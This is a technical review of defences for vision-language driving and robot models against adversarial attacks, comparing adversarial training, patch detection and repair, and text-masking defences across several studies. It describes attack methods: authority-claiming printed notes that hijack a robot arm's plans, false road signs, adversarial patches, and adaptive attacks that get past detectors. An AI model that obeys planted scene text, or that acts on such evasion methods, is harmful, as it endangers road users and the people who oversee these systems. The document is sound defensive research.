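Watching a sign for longer helps only against misreadings. The system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) accepts a temporary speed limit after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames and getting the same reading in at least 80% of them. A false sign on a post would pass this test as easily as a real one. An electronic board that alternates between messages could fail it, so it needs separate treatment.

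Burbano and colleagues reject two simpler solutions for public roads. A household robot could accept orders only from people it knows, but a car has to respond to strangers, such as flaggers at roadworks. Filtering out all text would remove one of the main reasons for using a VLM.

### Defences tested on other tasks

Burbano and colleagues tested no defence. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving VLAs, describes defences for these systems as largely unexplored. Two studies from outside driving do give figures for defences.

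Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables. Three VLMs planned the arm's actions from photographs. As a control, which CHAI lacked, they included a friendly note with no instruction, and it never caused the errors that the attacks aimed for. Notes that only looked like labels also failed every time, while notes that claimed authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the combined success rate of all the attack notes under each of three defences.

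| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all detected text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so they were following text they had read. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3-VL's low rate to overlooking the notes, but the model apparently also rejected most of the notes it discussed. When their reasoning mentioned the note, GPT-4o obeyed it about 77% of the time, Gemini 58% and Qwen3-VL 21%.

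Masking looks better in the sorting task than it would on a road, because the arm never had to read anything. On a road, it would blank out the number on every speed limit sign. The warning has a milder form of the same flaw, since a car can't ignore all text in the scene. If it is told to ignore only unofficial text, it still has to work out which text has authority. The second check is more promising for driving because it compares the plan with the original task. But the checking model is given the same note and could also be misled by it, and a route to a destination doesn't determine what to do at a closed road.

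Lu and colleagues try to preserve useful text. Their method finds words that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the image, replacing those words with different irrelevant ones in each copy. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, the method uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original image. Across four models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that attacks had caused and turned about 1% or less of the right answers wrong. Asking a model to look for suspicious text before answering corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors.

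The method also retained about 80% of Qwen2.5-VL's performance on ordinary questions that require reading. Deleting the suspect text retained 37 to 42 points less across the three open models tested. These questions suit the method because, when the answer is a word in the picture and that word is replaced, the model usually gives different answers for the two copies. But if the question is "What should the car do?" and the words on a "road closed" board are replaced, the model might answer "drive on" for both copies, and the method would accept the mistake. Lu and colleagues did not test driving questions.

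### Whether a collision check would be enough

Driving companies can reasonably reply to CHAI that the VLM does not make the final decision. In Ismail's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), a representative of the driving-technology company Mobileye argued that such an attack matters only if a car relies on a VLA alone for sensing and control. Mobileye combines several models with separate safety rules. It also uses map data from other vehicles, so its system can give less weight to a new sign that other cars have not followed.

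An independent collision check would probably have stopped the robotic car, because the obstacle was directly in front of it. Such a check should also make a car brake for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, whatever the VLM has read. CHAI doesn't test a system with this kind of check, so its 81.8% is not an estimate of how often a commercial car would hit someone.

But a collision check looks for objects in the car's path, and a false sign can cause harm even when the path is clear. If a car turns the wrong way into an empty one-way street, it has nothing to brake for until another vehicle appears, which may be too late. The same applies if it passes a red light before the cross traffic arrives. Preventing these mistakes requires the map and traffic-law checks, which are also the most likely to reject a genuine detour.

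An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail in February 2026 that no production car was yet controlled solely by a VLM. XPENG has since given its cars a VLA that produces driving actions. How vulnerable those cars are to false signs would depend on what other checks they apply to those actions.

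## Training on attacked images: what adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training changes the model itself, unlike map checks and collision checks, which try to catch its mistakes. Developers train the model on attacked images paired with the right answers, so that it learns to answer correctly despite the attack.

### How the training works

Ordinary training takes a batch of images, measures the model's error with a loss (a number that rises as the answers get worse), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Adversarial training adds a step before the adjustment. With the weights fixed, the training program searches for the change to each image, within a set limit, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Each batch needs a new search because the changes that raise the loss most may differ after the weights are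 adjusted.

Let yᵢ be the right answer for image Iᵢ, L the loss and f the model with weights θ. With e again the limit on the change dᵢ, the aim is

min over θ of (1/N) Σ max L(yᵢ, f(Iᵢ + dᵢ; θ)), where ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ e.

The maximum is the inner search and the minimum is the outer update. A large network allows too many changes to test them all, so the program approximates the maximum by taking a few steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, trimming the change back to the limit after each step. If the search is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks, and a developer who tests it with the same search will overestimate its robustness.

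A classifier may have to give up useful evidence to resist the worst change to an image. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier has to separate stop signs (y = +1) from other signs (y = −1) using two measurements. The first, x₁, describes the sign's outline. It equals y in 90% of images and −y in the other 10%, where leaves or a poor angle disguise the shape. The second, x₂, measures a faint difference in the printing and always equals 0.1y. The classifier computes the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "stop sign" if it is positive.

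With weights of 1 and 12, a stop sign scores 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 if its outline is clear and −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 if it is misleading. Both scores are positive, and the corresponding scores for other signs are negative, so the classifier is always right. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the worst change lowers a stop sign's score by 0.2 × (1 + 12) = 2.6. This makes both scores negative, and the opposite change makes other signs' scores positive, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

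Adversarial training would reduce the second weight, because the second clue is the easier one to forge, even though it is the more accurate. With weights of 1 and 0, the attack lowers a clear stop sign's score only from 1 to 0.8, so the classifier is right on 90% of images with or without an attack. Its accuracy on clean images has fallen by 10 points, and no other positive weights would avoid this loss while withstanding the attack. The classifier gets the misleading outlines right only if w₂ is more than 10 times w₁, but it gets the clear ones right under attack only if w₂ is less than 8 times w₁. A more complex classifier would face the same problem, because the attacker can turn a stop sign measured at (1, 0.1) and a different sign measured at (1, −0.1) into the same point, (1, 0).

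### Hardening the image encoder

Each step of the inner search requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten steps and an update take about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step. In a VLM, most of that computation would go into the language model, although the attack enters through the image. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for an attacked image as for the clean one, the language model receives nearly the same input and needs no retraining. Developers can also use one hardened encoder in several VLMs.

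The early work on this idea concerned CLIP, whose image encoder Dolphins and LLaVA use. A method from 2022 called TeCoA trained the encoder with labels. Let E be the encoder in training and T(k) the vector that CLIP's text encoder gives to a caption naming class k. TeCoA's loss for an attacked image of class y is

−log [ exp(cos(E(I + d), T(y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(E(I + d), T(k))) ],

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is small when the attacked image matches the right caption much better than the others.

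Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced this with a method called FARE, which needs no labels. If E₀ is the original encoder, FARE's loss is

‖E(I + d) − E₀(I)‖².

This is the squared distance between the attacked image's new vector and the clean image's original one. In both methods, the search adjusts d to maximise the loss, and the update changes E to reduce it.

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two faults in TeCoA. It protects only the match between images and captions for the classes in ImageNet, its training set, so the vectors for everything else can change. It also ignores the length of a vector, which the language model uses. Their results show the first fault. With a small limit on the changes to images, TeCoA raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered its average on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%. FARE scored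 74.2% on ImageNet and averaged 67.0% on the other datasets.

The next table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, in percent, after the team put the encoders into it. Both the training and the attacks allowed each colour value to change by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Encoder | General questions: clean | General questions: attacked | Reading text: clean | Reading text: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
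| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

With FARE, LLaVA lost 8% of its score on general questions about clean images and 26% of its score on reading text in them. In a driving model, that second loss would affect the reading of speed limits and lane notices. Hallucination also got worse. LLaVA's score on questions about whether an object was in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Halving the limit on pixel changes during training reduced the damage, and LLaVA with FARE then scored 31.9 on reading text in clean images and 9.1 in attacked ones.

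The defence did much better against attackers who wanted a specific output. In 150 attempts to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, the attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with FARE. Preventing one exact output is easier than preventing every mistake, but a car needs the broader protection because many different wrong answers can lead to a crash.

Later methods have tried to keep more of CLIP's general ability. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses full captions instead of class names to guide the attacks during training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) caps how far the image vectors may drift, and the cap depends on the image and the original text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) addresses a separate problem and argues that CLIP's text encoder also needs hardening.

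### A robot arm before and after training

The closest test of this approach on a model that acts comes from robotics. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, hardened the encoder of OpenVLA, an open VLA that controls a robot arm. They trained it against visible patches instead of faint changes across the whole image. With I′ as the image containing the patch, their objective is to minimise the average of

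½ ‖E(I) − E₀(I)‖² + ½ ‖E(I′) − E₀(I)‖².

The first term keeps the vectors for clean images close to their original values, and the second applies FARE's idea to a patch. The training program improved the patch as the encoder learned, and regularly restarted the patch from random noise so that the encoder would not adapt to a single pattern.

The team tested OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times with each of three random seeds. They developed one of the attacks, EDPA, and used it in training. Two others, UADA and UPA, came from another team. UADA pushes the arm's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, while UPA disrupts the direction of movement. The table gives failure rates in percent before and after training, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

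| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 → 17.9 | 12.0 → 17.3 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 48.1 → 49.0 | 25.3 → 26.8 |
| Random noise | 34.8 → 19.4 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 → 39.4 | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 73.9 | 100 → 91.2 | 100 → 65.8 |
| UPA | 99.1 → 46.6 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 99.6 → 86.7 | 97.4 → 61.4 |
| UADA | 98.9 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 97.4 → 78.3 |

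Xu and colleagues report that failure rates fell by 19.1% under UADA and 36.0% under UPA. These figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are almost the same, at 19.6% and 37.0%, because the arm failed nearly every time before. The hardened arm completed 22% of its tasks under UADA and 39% under UPA, compared with 73% when no patch was present. This is an improvement, but the arm is still not safe to use near an attacker.

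On clean images, adversarial training raised the failure rate by an average of only 1.5 points (the paper gives 1.6). Failures rose by 5.3 points in the Object suite, a relative increase of almost half, but fell by 4.1 points in the Goal suite.

The training helped least with the longest tasks, where UADA still caused failure 97.4% of the time, probably because a longer task gives the patch more chances to cause a mistake that makes the task fail. For example, if a robot arm has an 80% chance of completing each stage under attack, it will complete a five-stage task only 33% of the time. A car makes far more decisions on a trip than an arm does in any of these tasks, so a modest gain per decision could disappear over a journey.

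Random noise caused about 21 extra failures per hundred attempts before the training and almost none afterwards. This suggests that the encoder learned, in part, simply to tolerate an unfamiliar square in the picture. The study includes no comparison with an encoder trained on random patches alone, which would have shown how much of the protection against the real attacks came from the inner search.

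The choice of model mattered at least as much as adversarial training. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with a second camera on the arm's wrist, failed in 64.8% of attempts under EDPA without adversarial training, about as often as OpenVLA did with it. A different two-camera model, π0, failed in 46.1%. Each model faced patches made for it. The models differ in training data as well as cameras, and π0 also performed better without a patch, so the second camera may explain only part of the gap. But developers of a car with several cameras and lidar have reason to compare adversarial training with better use of the sensors they already have.

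A newer method has produced larger gains on the same arm model. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that Xu's training keeps the image vectors stable overall but neglects attention, the weights that set how much each part of an image contributes to an action. Their patch attack draws attention away from the gripper and the target object. Their defence trains the encoder to keep attention where an untouched copy of the model places it on the clean image. This cut OpenVLA's average failure rate under the new attack from 100% to 28.6%, though rates in the four suites ranged from 14.2% to 56.8%. With a real arm and printed patches, success rose from 23% to 65% over 100 attempts per condition.

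The real-arm result shows that the gain can persist with an actual camera and changing viewpoints. But the same team designed the attack and the defence, and both focus on the model's attention. An attack that didn't target attention would be a harder test of the defence.

None of these failure rates applies to driving. The arm works at a table, and Xu's patches span about 22% of the image's width, compared with 5 to 7% for the bus shelter patch at 10 metres. All the attacks also produced patches resembling a robot arm, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the encoder had overfitted to the arm's appearance. A driving encoder may have different weaknesses.

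### Results for driving networks

The most detailed driving evidence concerns networks without a language model. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained UniAD and VAD, two open networks that turn camera images into a planned path using connected parts for perception, prediction and planning. Changing only the image would give the later parts little training against disturbances, so the method disturbed the input of each part. It chose all the disturbances to increase the network's total loss and kept adjusting how much each part counted towards that total.

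The next table shows the planning error before and after training. This error is the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds. PGD is the step-by-step search described above, and AutoAttack combines several searches.

| Condition | UniAD before | UniAD after | VAD before | VAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
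| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the training removed 0.77 metres of error under AutoAttack and added 0.20 metres on clean images. If a share p of frames were under attack, the average error would fall only when

0.77p > 0.20(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 21%. Few cars will ever meet attacks that often. The case for the training therefore rests on large errors being much more dangerous than small ones. An extra 20 centimetres may be harmless in most frames, while an error of 2.5 metres can put a car in the next lane. Average distances can't settle this, because they don't show how often either network would have hit something.

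Hardening appears to hurt VAD more than it helps, raising its error by 0.35 metres on clean images and lowering it by at most 0.11 metres under attack. However, the clean figure may be wrong. The hardened VAD has a lower error under PGD than on clean images, which is odd, and its clean error of 1.08 metres matches UniAD's before adversarial training. The paper's text also reports a 0.58-metre reduction for VAD that doesn't appear in its table. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD did worse still, increasing VAD's error under all six attacks in the table, so developers can't assume that training on attacks will make a model more resistant to them.

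Zhang and colleagues also had the networks drive in CARLA while adding a fixed disturbance to the images. The attack cut VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. After adversarial training, VAD scored 35.4 under attack according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so training recovered either about four fifths of the loss or about a tenth. UniAD braked successfully in 14.5% of emergencies without an attack, 7.3% with one, and 27.4% with an attack after training. Both networks failed most emergency tests in every condition. The paper doesn't report how the trained networks drove without an attack, so the results don't show whether training made normal driving worse.

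Freezing the parts of UniAD near the input during this training made little difference, but freezing the planner clearly reduced the benefit. This may be because the training also added disturbances inside the network, including in the planner, which had to learn to handle them. Even so, the result raises the possibility that a VLA with a hardened encoder and an untouched action decoder would be less protected than it could be.

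There appears to be no published test of an adversarially trained driving VLM. *NutVLM* (2026), a defence designed for driving VLMs, tunes the prompt at run time instead. The inner search for attacks would also be harder for these models than for UniAD. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that an effective attack has to work over a sequence of frames and for differently worded instructions. A training program would have to search for changes that meet both conditions, which would take many times the computation of a search on one image and one question.

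### New attacks and the cost of keeping up

Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE on images prepared against a different model, as in the natural-robustness study, and on images prepared against FARE itself. The first set cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder. With FARE, LLaVA scored 105.3 on the same images, as high as it did on clean ones. On images prepared against FARE, its score fell to 40.9.

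Zhang and colleagues tried attacks designed for their own training method, inserting disturbances inside UniAD to target its planner. Training reduced the planning error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies that about 2.5 metres remained, as much as an ordinary attack caused before any defence. This is a severe test, because attackers on the street can't usually insert disturbances between a car's software components, but it shows that a specially designed attack can still cause large errors in a network that looks well protected. For OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches for the hardened encoder. If they reused patches made for the original, the true failure rates could be higher than those in their table.

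Adversarial training on one kind of image change may offer little protection against another. Robust CLIP's training covers only faint changes across the whole image, not printed patches or written commands. If the training makes an encoder less able to recognise text, it might miss some false commands, but it would also miss genuine notices.

Training with larger disturbances doesn't reliably make up for this. In the module-wise study, UniAD did best with moderate disturbances, and larger ones raised its error under attack again. Three passes through the data cut the error from 2.43 to 1.72 metres, but five passes cut it only to 1.68. Each pass took a full day on eight data-centre processors, and a company would have to repeat the work when it changed the network or learned of a new attack.

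Hardening an encoder alone takes much less computation. FARE needed only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Either way, the model runs no slower afterwards, a considerable advantage in a car. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by editing suspicious areas of the image while OpenVLA runs. The method takes an average of 549 milliseconds for each control step, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.6 metres.

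The training may also help when nobody is attacking. The hardened UniAD's average error was 0.15 metres lower under simulated snow, frost, spatter and three other kinds of natural image damage. These kinds of damage leave much of the scene visible, but training can't recover the hidden digit on a speed limit sign if the image doesn't contain it.

### Training on randomly masked images

Masking also alters training images, but it covers parts of them at random instead of looking for the worst change. If M is a mask, the aim is

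min over θ of (1/N) Σ mean L(yᵢ, f((1 − M)Iᵢ; θ)),

where the mean is over random masks. Adversarial training has a maximum in its place. The difference matters for rare failures. If one covering in 10,000 makes a model miss a stop sign, that covering has almost no effect on the mean, so the training does little to correct it. An inner search that found it would concentrate on it.

Developers have long used masking to pre-train image encoders. A network that learns to fill in the missing parts of pictures has to learn how the parts of a scene usually fit together, which gives it features that are useful for other tasks. This should help when a branch or a dirty lens blocks part of the view, but evidence that it makes a driving VLM safer is lacking. The closest evidence comes from the random-noise patches in the OpenVLA study, which show that a hardened encoder can tolerate a random covering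 very well and still fail in most attempts against a covering designed as an attack. The study doesn't show what masking alone would have achieved.

Both kinds of training can also teach a model to guess. Xu and colleagues warn that their patches sometimes cover important objects and that this could harm the encoder. Their training objective rewards the encoder for producing the same vector whether or not the object is visible. When the object is hidden, the encoder can minimise its squared error by producing the average of the vectors for everything that might be there, weighted by probability. The language model then receives a vector that resembles the usual contents of such a scene, with no clear sign that part of the view was missing.

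Developers could avoid some of this by updating the labelled answer when they alter the image. The answer should stay the same if a mask hides only a sign's border, but change to "can't tell" or a set of probabilities if the mask hides the part that distinguishes one sign from another. This needs more careful labels than either method normally uses, because someone has to decide which parts of each image the answer depends on.

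## Detecting and repairing an attacked image before the model answers

A developer can check each image for tampering and remove anything suspicious before it reaches the model, instead of retraining the model. *NutVLM* takes this approach with Dolphins and three general-purpose VLMs. The system greys out patches, but when it detects tampering across the whole image, it leaves the image as it is and adds words to the question.

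### How NutVLM sorts and repairs an image

NutVLM's detector extends NutNet, a defence for conventional object detectors introduced in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). A small network redraws the image block by block, and the system measures the error in each block. Road, sky and brickwork should come out nearly right. An adversarial patch usually comes out badly because it looks unlike the images the network was trained on.

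NutVLM computes three statistics from these errors:

- the size of the error, S, which is the average over all blocks in a single frame, or over the worst 5% of errors in a video
- the spread, H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is block i's share of the total error. The system rescales H so that 1 means a perfectly even spread
- the concentration, C, which is the share of the total error in the largest group of neighbouring high-error blocks.

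It combines the spread and the concentration into

K = C × (1 − H)^0.8.

NutVLM classifies an image as attacked if S is above 0.2 or K is above 0.03. It then treats the attack as a patch if K is above 0.02, and as a change to the whole image otherwise.

Suppose somebody has stuck a patch over the first digit of a 30 sign, and the frame is divided into 100 blocks. The four blocks around the patch have an error of 0.5 each and the other 96 have 0.02 each (these errors are invented). The average error is 0.039, too low for the size test to detect the patch. But the four blocks hold 51% of the total error and the spread is 0.79, which makes K about 0.15. NutVLM therefore classes the image as patched, paints the suspicious area grey and passes the image to the VLM with the original question.

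If every block had an error of 0.25 instead, K would be zero and S would be above 0.2, so the system would conclude that someone had altered the whole image. However, any image that fails only the concentration test has a K above 0.03 and so counts as patched. An image-wide attack that keeps S at or below 0.2 therefore never gets the treatment meant for it.

That treatment first uses CLIP to check how well the picture matches the question. If the match is poor, NutVLM moves the question's vector in three small steps towards CLIP's vector for the picture, with a penalty for straying from the original question. It then finds the vocabulary entries closest to the result and adds them to the question. In the paper's example, the added text consists of run-together fragments such as "thisvideo" and some exclamation marks, so a person can't tell from reading it why it should help.

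The search also relies on CLIP's vector for the attacked picture. The main test attack, by Wang and colleagues, is designed to move that vector towards a false description of the scene, so moving the question in the same direction could reinforce the false description. The attack and the defence may use different versions of CLIP, which might reduce the problem but not remove it.

### What the patch was covering

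Greying out the patch removes the attacker's pattern but doesn't restore the digit underneath. The VLM then has the same problem as when a parked van hid the digit, and with the odds assumed in that example, it can't be right more than 60% of the time. This is still an improvement if the patch would have made the model report a limit of 80. But the car gets the full benefit only if the model answers that it can't read the number instead of guessing.

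NutVLM's developers tried covering the patch with an alert sign instead of plain grey, but the average score on patched signs was lower, at 49.2 compared with 56.3. They concluded that the alert distracted the model. They didn't test a separate message to the planner that part of the sign was missing, which could help without adding another sign for the VLM to interpret.

Greying out a patch can hide things the car needs to see, depending on where the patch is. The bus shelter patch in the Clemson study covered only an advertisement, so greying it out would lose nothing the car needed. Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM, their defence for robot arms, in a similarly favourable setting, with every patch in the background of the robot's view. RECLAIM finds areas that attract unusual attention from OpenVLA, after allowing for the attention that the arm and gripper would normally attract. It tries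 nine edits on each area, including greying, blurring and filling in from the surroundings. An edit qualifies if it reduces attention to the area and if a different kind of edit produces a similar pattern of attention across the rest of the picture. RECLAIM then favours qualifying edits that also make the next action less uncertain, and leaves the picture unchanged if no edit is good enough.

| Repair under a UADA patch attack | Tasks completed |
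|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Greying only | 37.5% |
| Filling in only | 47.9% |
| Choice of nine edits | 52.9% |

Without a patch or a defence, the arm completed 68.8% of its tasks. Filling in the patch worked better than greying it out, probably because the surrounding colours are a good guide to what a patch on a tabletop covers. On a speed limit sign, those colours don't show which digit is covered, so filling in might leave a blank area that looks genuine, whereas greying is cruder but leaves a visible gap. A generative model could even invent a plausible digit.

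A repair can also remove something real. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence designed to work without examples of attacks. It looks for areas that don't belong in the scene and whose image quality differs from the rest. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested PAD on photographs of people with printed patches. PAD found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused the detector to make errors. In a car, a defence that masked a pedestrian could be more dangerous than the attack.

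### Small gains on scores that are hard to interpret

In tests with patched signs, NutVLM raised Dolphins' average score from 52.48 to 56.31. GPT-4o-mini scored the written answers, and the average covers clean images and four strengths of attack. Even the strongest attack lowered the undefended score by less than five points, from 55.57 to 50.86. NutVLM recovered 2.78 of those points, and raised the score by 6.36 points under the weakest attack. The developers attribute the smaller gain under the strongest attack to larger patches, which hide more of the sign.

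Dolphins scored 58.82 with the weakest patches greyed out, higher than it scored on clean signs with or without the defence. Covering part of a sign doesn't make it easier to read, so a difference of about three points can evidently arise for reasons unrelated to the attack.

For image-wide attacks, each score averages accuracy, similarity to the wording of a reference answer, and a language model's rating. The next table shows the six kinds of question on which NutVLM's developers tested Dolphins. The last row averages the rows above.

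| Question | Clean, undefended | Strongest attack, undefended | Strongest attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 47.75 | 35.40 | 38.50 |
| Traffic lights | 62.20 | 59.03 | 54.77 |
| Time of day | 36.79 | 40.47 | 45.28 |
| Type of scene | 47.45 | 46.69 | 47.03 |
| Objects | 37.04 | 33.82 | 35.84 |
| Detailed description | 38.96 | 36.44 | 28.96 |
| Average | 45.03 | 41.98 | 41.73 |

The paper reports that the defence raised the overall score from 40.86 to 41.74. But the six undefended scores average 41.98, so either the paper's overall figure for this attack or at least one of the six scores must be wrong. If the six scores are correct, the defence slightly lowered the overall score.

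Even a real gain of 0.88 points would mean little for driving. It could come from better wording, and the average gives traffic lights the same weight as the time of day, which a car can get from its clock. The traffic-light score fell by 4.26 points at this level, although it rose by one to two points on clean images and under the two weakest attacks. Dolphins may have misread more lights or only described them differently. A count of red lights reported as green would be far more useful than this score.

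NutVLM also raised the score on clean images, from 45.03 to 46.83, twice the reported gain under the strongest attack. The defence should leave clean images and their questions unchanged, so it must have wrongly flagged some as attacked. With LLaVA, the defended score under one attack was 50.46, well above the undefended model's 43.93 on clean images. Undoing an attack can't recover more than the original picture contained, so the extra words must be doing something else, such as changing the style of the answers in a way that raises the score. The developers take such results as evidence of robustness, but the study has no control with unrelated extra words.

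The search for words doesn't clearly outperform greying either, even on image-wide attacks. The paper reports average scores of 44.99 for the search and 44.80 for greying. But the search's average includes a score of 46.83 for the weakest attack, which the main results list as 45.71. Using the lower figure brings the search's average down to 44.77, just below greying's.

Ordinary image filters did no better. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can remove faint perturbations but also blur small lettering. In NutVLM's comparison, it lowered Dolphins' score by 1.6 to 2.7 points at every level, including on clean images. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel's value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, changed the score by less than one point in either direction. Filters are also unlikely to stop printed patches, whose patterns must already survive a camera's blur. Horiba,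 Aoki and colleagues (2026) note in *Detect and Suppress* that JPEG compression and blurring gave only limited protection against patches in earlier robot tests.

### Harmless stickers, dirt and shadows

Evaluators often summarise a detector with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacks that the detector catches. On driving data, NutVLM's detector reached an F1 of 73.94% and an accuracy of 71.89%. This is a clear improvement on NutNet, which scored 53.04% and 48.37%, but the detector still misclassified more than a quarter of the images.

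The detector scores higher on two general image collections, with an accuracy of about 86% and an F1 of about 92% at recognising attacks. But these figures match what a test containing only attacked images would produce, and such a test can't measure false alarms. With no clean images, precision is always 1, so catching 85.6% of attacks gives an F1 of 2 × 0.856 / 1.856, or 92.2%.

The rule uses only the pattern of errors in the redrawn image, so a football sticker, a splash of mud or a hard-edged shadow may well trigger it by producing the same numbers as the patched sign in the example. The developers chose the CLIP threshold partly to filter out environmental noise, but that check applies only to image-wide changes. The paper reports no test with harmless stickers, dirt or shadows.

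Zhu and colleagues ran such a control on RECLAIM. They replaced the adversarial patch with a plain grey square or with the same pattern after scrambling its pixels. Neither did much harm by itself, but switching on the defence reduced the share of completed tasks from 67.9% to 59.2% with the grey square and from 69.6% to 61.3% with the scrambled pattern. If all failures count equally, the defence would be worthwhile only if more than about one in seven of these odd patches were real attacks. On city streets, where stickers and posters are common, the true share is surely far lower.

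Most of the harm came in the longest tasks. Their completion rate fell by 25 percentage points with either harmless patch, and from 50% to 30% with no patch. The drop with no patch is a difference of only four runs out of 20, but each result with a harmless patch comes from 60 runs.

A more accurate detector reduces this damage. Horiba and colleagues found a signal inside robot VLAs that rises when a patch appears, and they suppress it only when a separate detector flags a patch. The table shows how often two robot models completed their tasks. In the attacked condition, the patch appeared ten times per run.

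| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 54.4% | 41.4% |
| No patch, suppression after an alarm | 54.6% | 36.6% |
| No patch, constant suppression | 35.2% | 19.0% |
| Patch, no defence | 26.0% | 6.2% |
| Patch, suppression after an alarm | 32.4% | 7.6% |

For π0.5, the detector eliminated the large losses caused by constant suppression, but the gain under attack was small. SmolVLA lost more performance without a patch than it gained under attack. On π0.5, the detector raised false alarms on 0.39% to 0.71% of patch-free steps, which is low for this research. With that false alarm rate, a car checking ten frames a second would still have a false alarm every 14 to 26 seconds on average.

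### Attackers who know about the defence

The NutVLM paper calls its main test attack adaptive. The attack is adapted to driving models, but Wang and colleagues published it a year before NutVLM, so they could not have designed it to evade this detector. The paper describes no attack by someone who knew how the defence worked. RECLAIM's tests also used patches prepared in advance.

Zheng and colleagues provide a better guide, although they tested pedestrian detectors instead of VLMs. They compared eleven defences using 94 kinds of patch. Against ordinary attacks, NutNet did best overall, raising the average precision for detecting people (a combined measure of missed people and false detections) from 30.7% to 76.5%. NAPGuard traced the patches' outlines much more accurately than NutNet but protected the detectors slightly less well. A detection score such as NutVLM's F1 is therefore weak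 evidence of how much a defence will help.

Attackers who knew about the defences could substantially bypass many of them. If a defence relies on redrawing the image, an attacker can look for a pattern that fools the vision model and is also easy to redraw. This extra requirement may weaken the attack, but NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which repairs images with a generative process that is harder to plan around because it is random. PAD also held up relatively well because it uses a complex segmentation model. Both DIFFender and PAD were slow, however, taking about 12 and 30 seconds per image respectively.

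Patches that resembled ordinary pictures, such as a dog, were also harder to remove. NutNet improved average precision by 7 to 10 points on these, compared with 31 to 38 on three more conventional attacks. The natural-looking patches did less damage, though, leaving average precision above 70% without any defence. Training on a wider range of patches helped three other defences, but NutVLM's developers didn't report whether their detector could handle natural-looking ones.

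### Delay

*AntiStyler*, a paper on another patch defence, says such methods are often slow and perform worse on harmless images. NutNet adds only 8% to a detector's running time, according to *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*. NutVLM's search for extra words reduces the processing rate from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second, a delay of about a tenth of a second per frame. The developers call this negligible, and it is small compared with the time the rest of the system takes. At 0.44 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 32 metres between answers, so the test setup was far too slow for driving even without the search.

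RECLAIM averages 549 milliseconds per step, but that average includes long pauses. Ordinary steps take 263 milliseconds, while a full search for suspicious areas, run every 20 steps, takes 5.9 seconds. A robot arm can pause for that long, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 81 metres in that time.

### Adding sensors instead of repairing the picture

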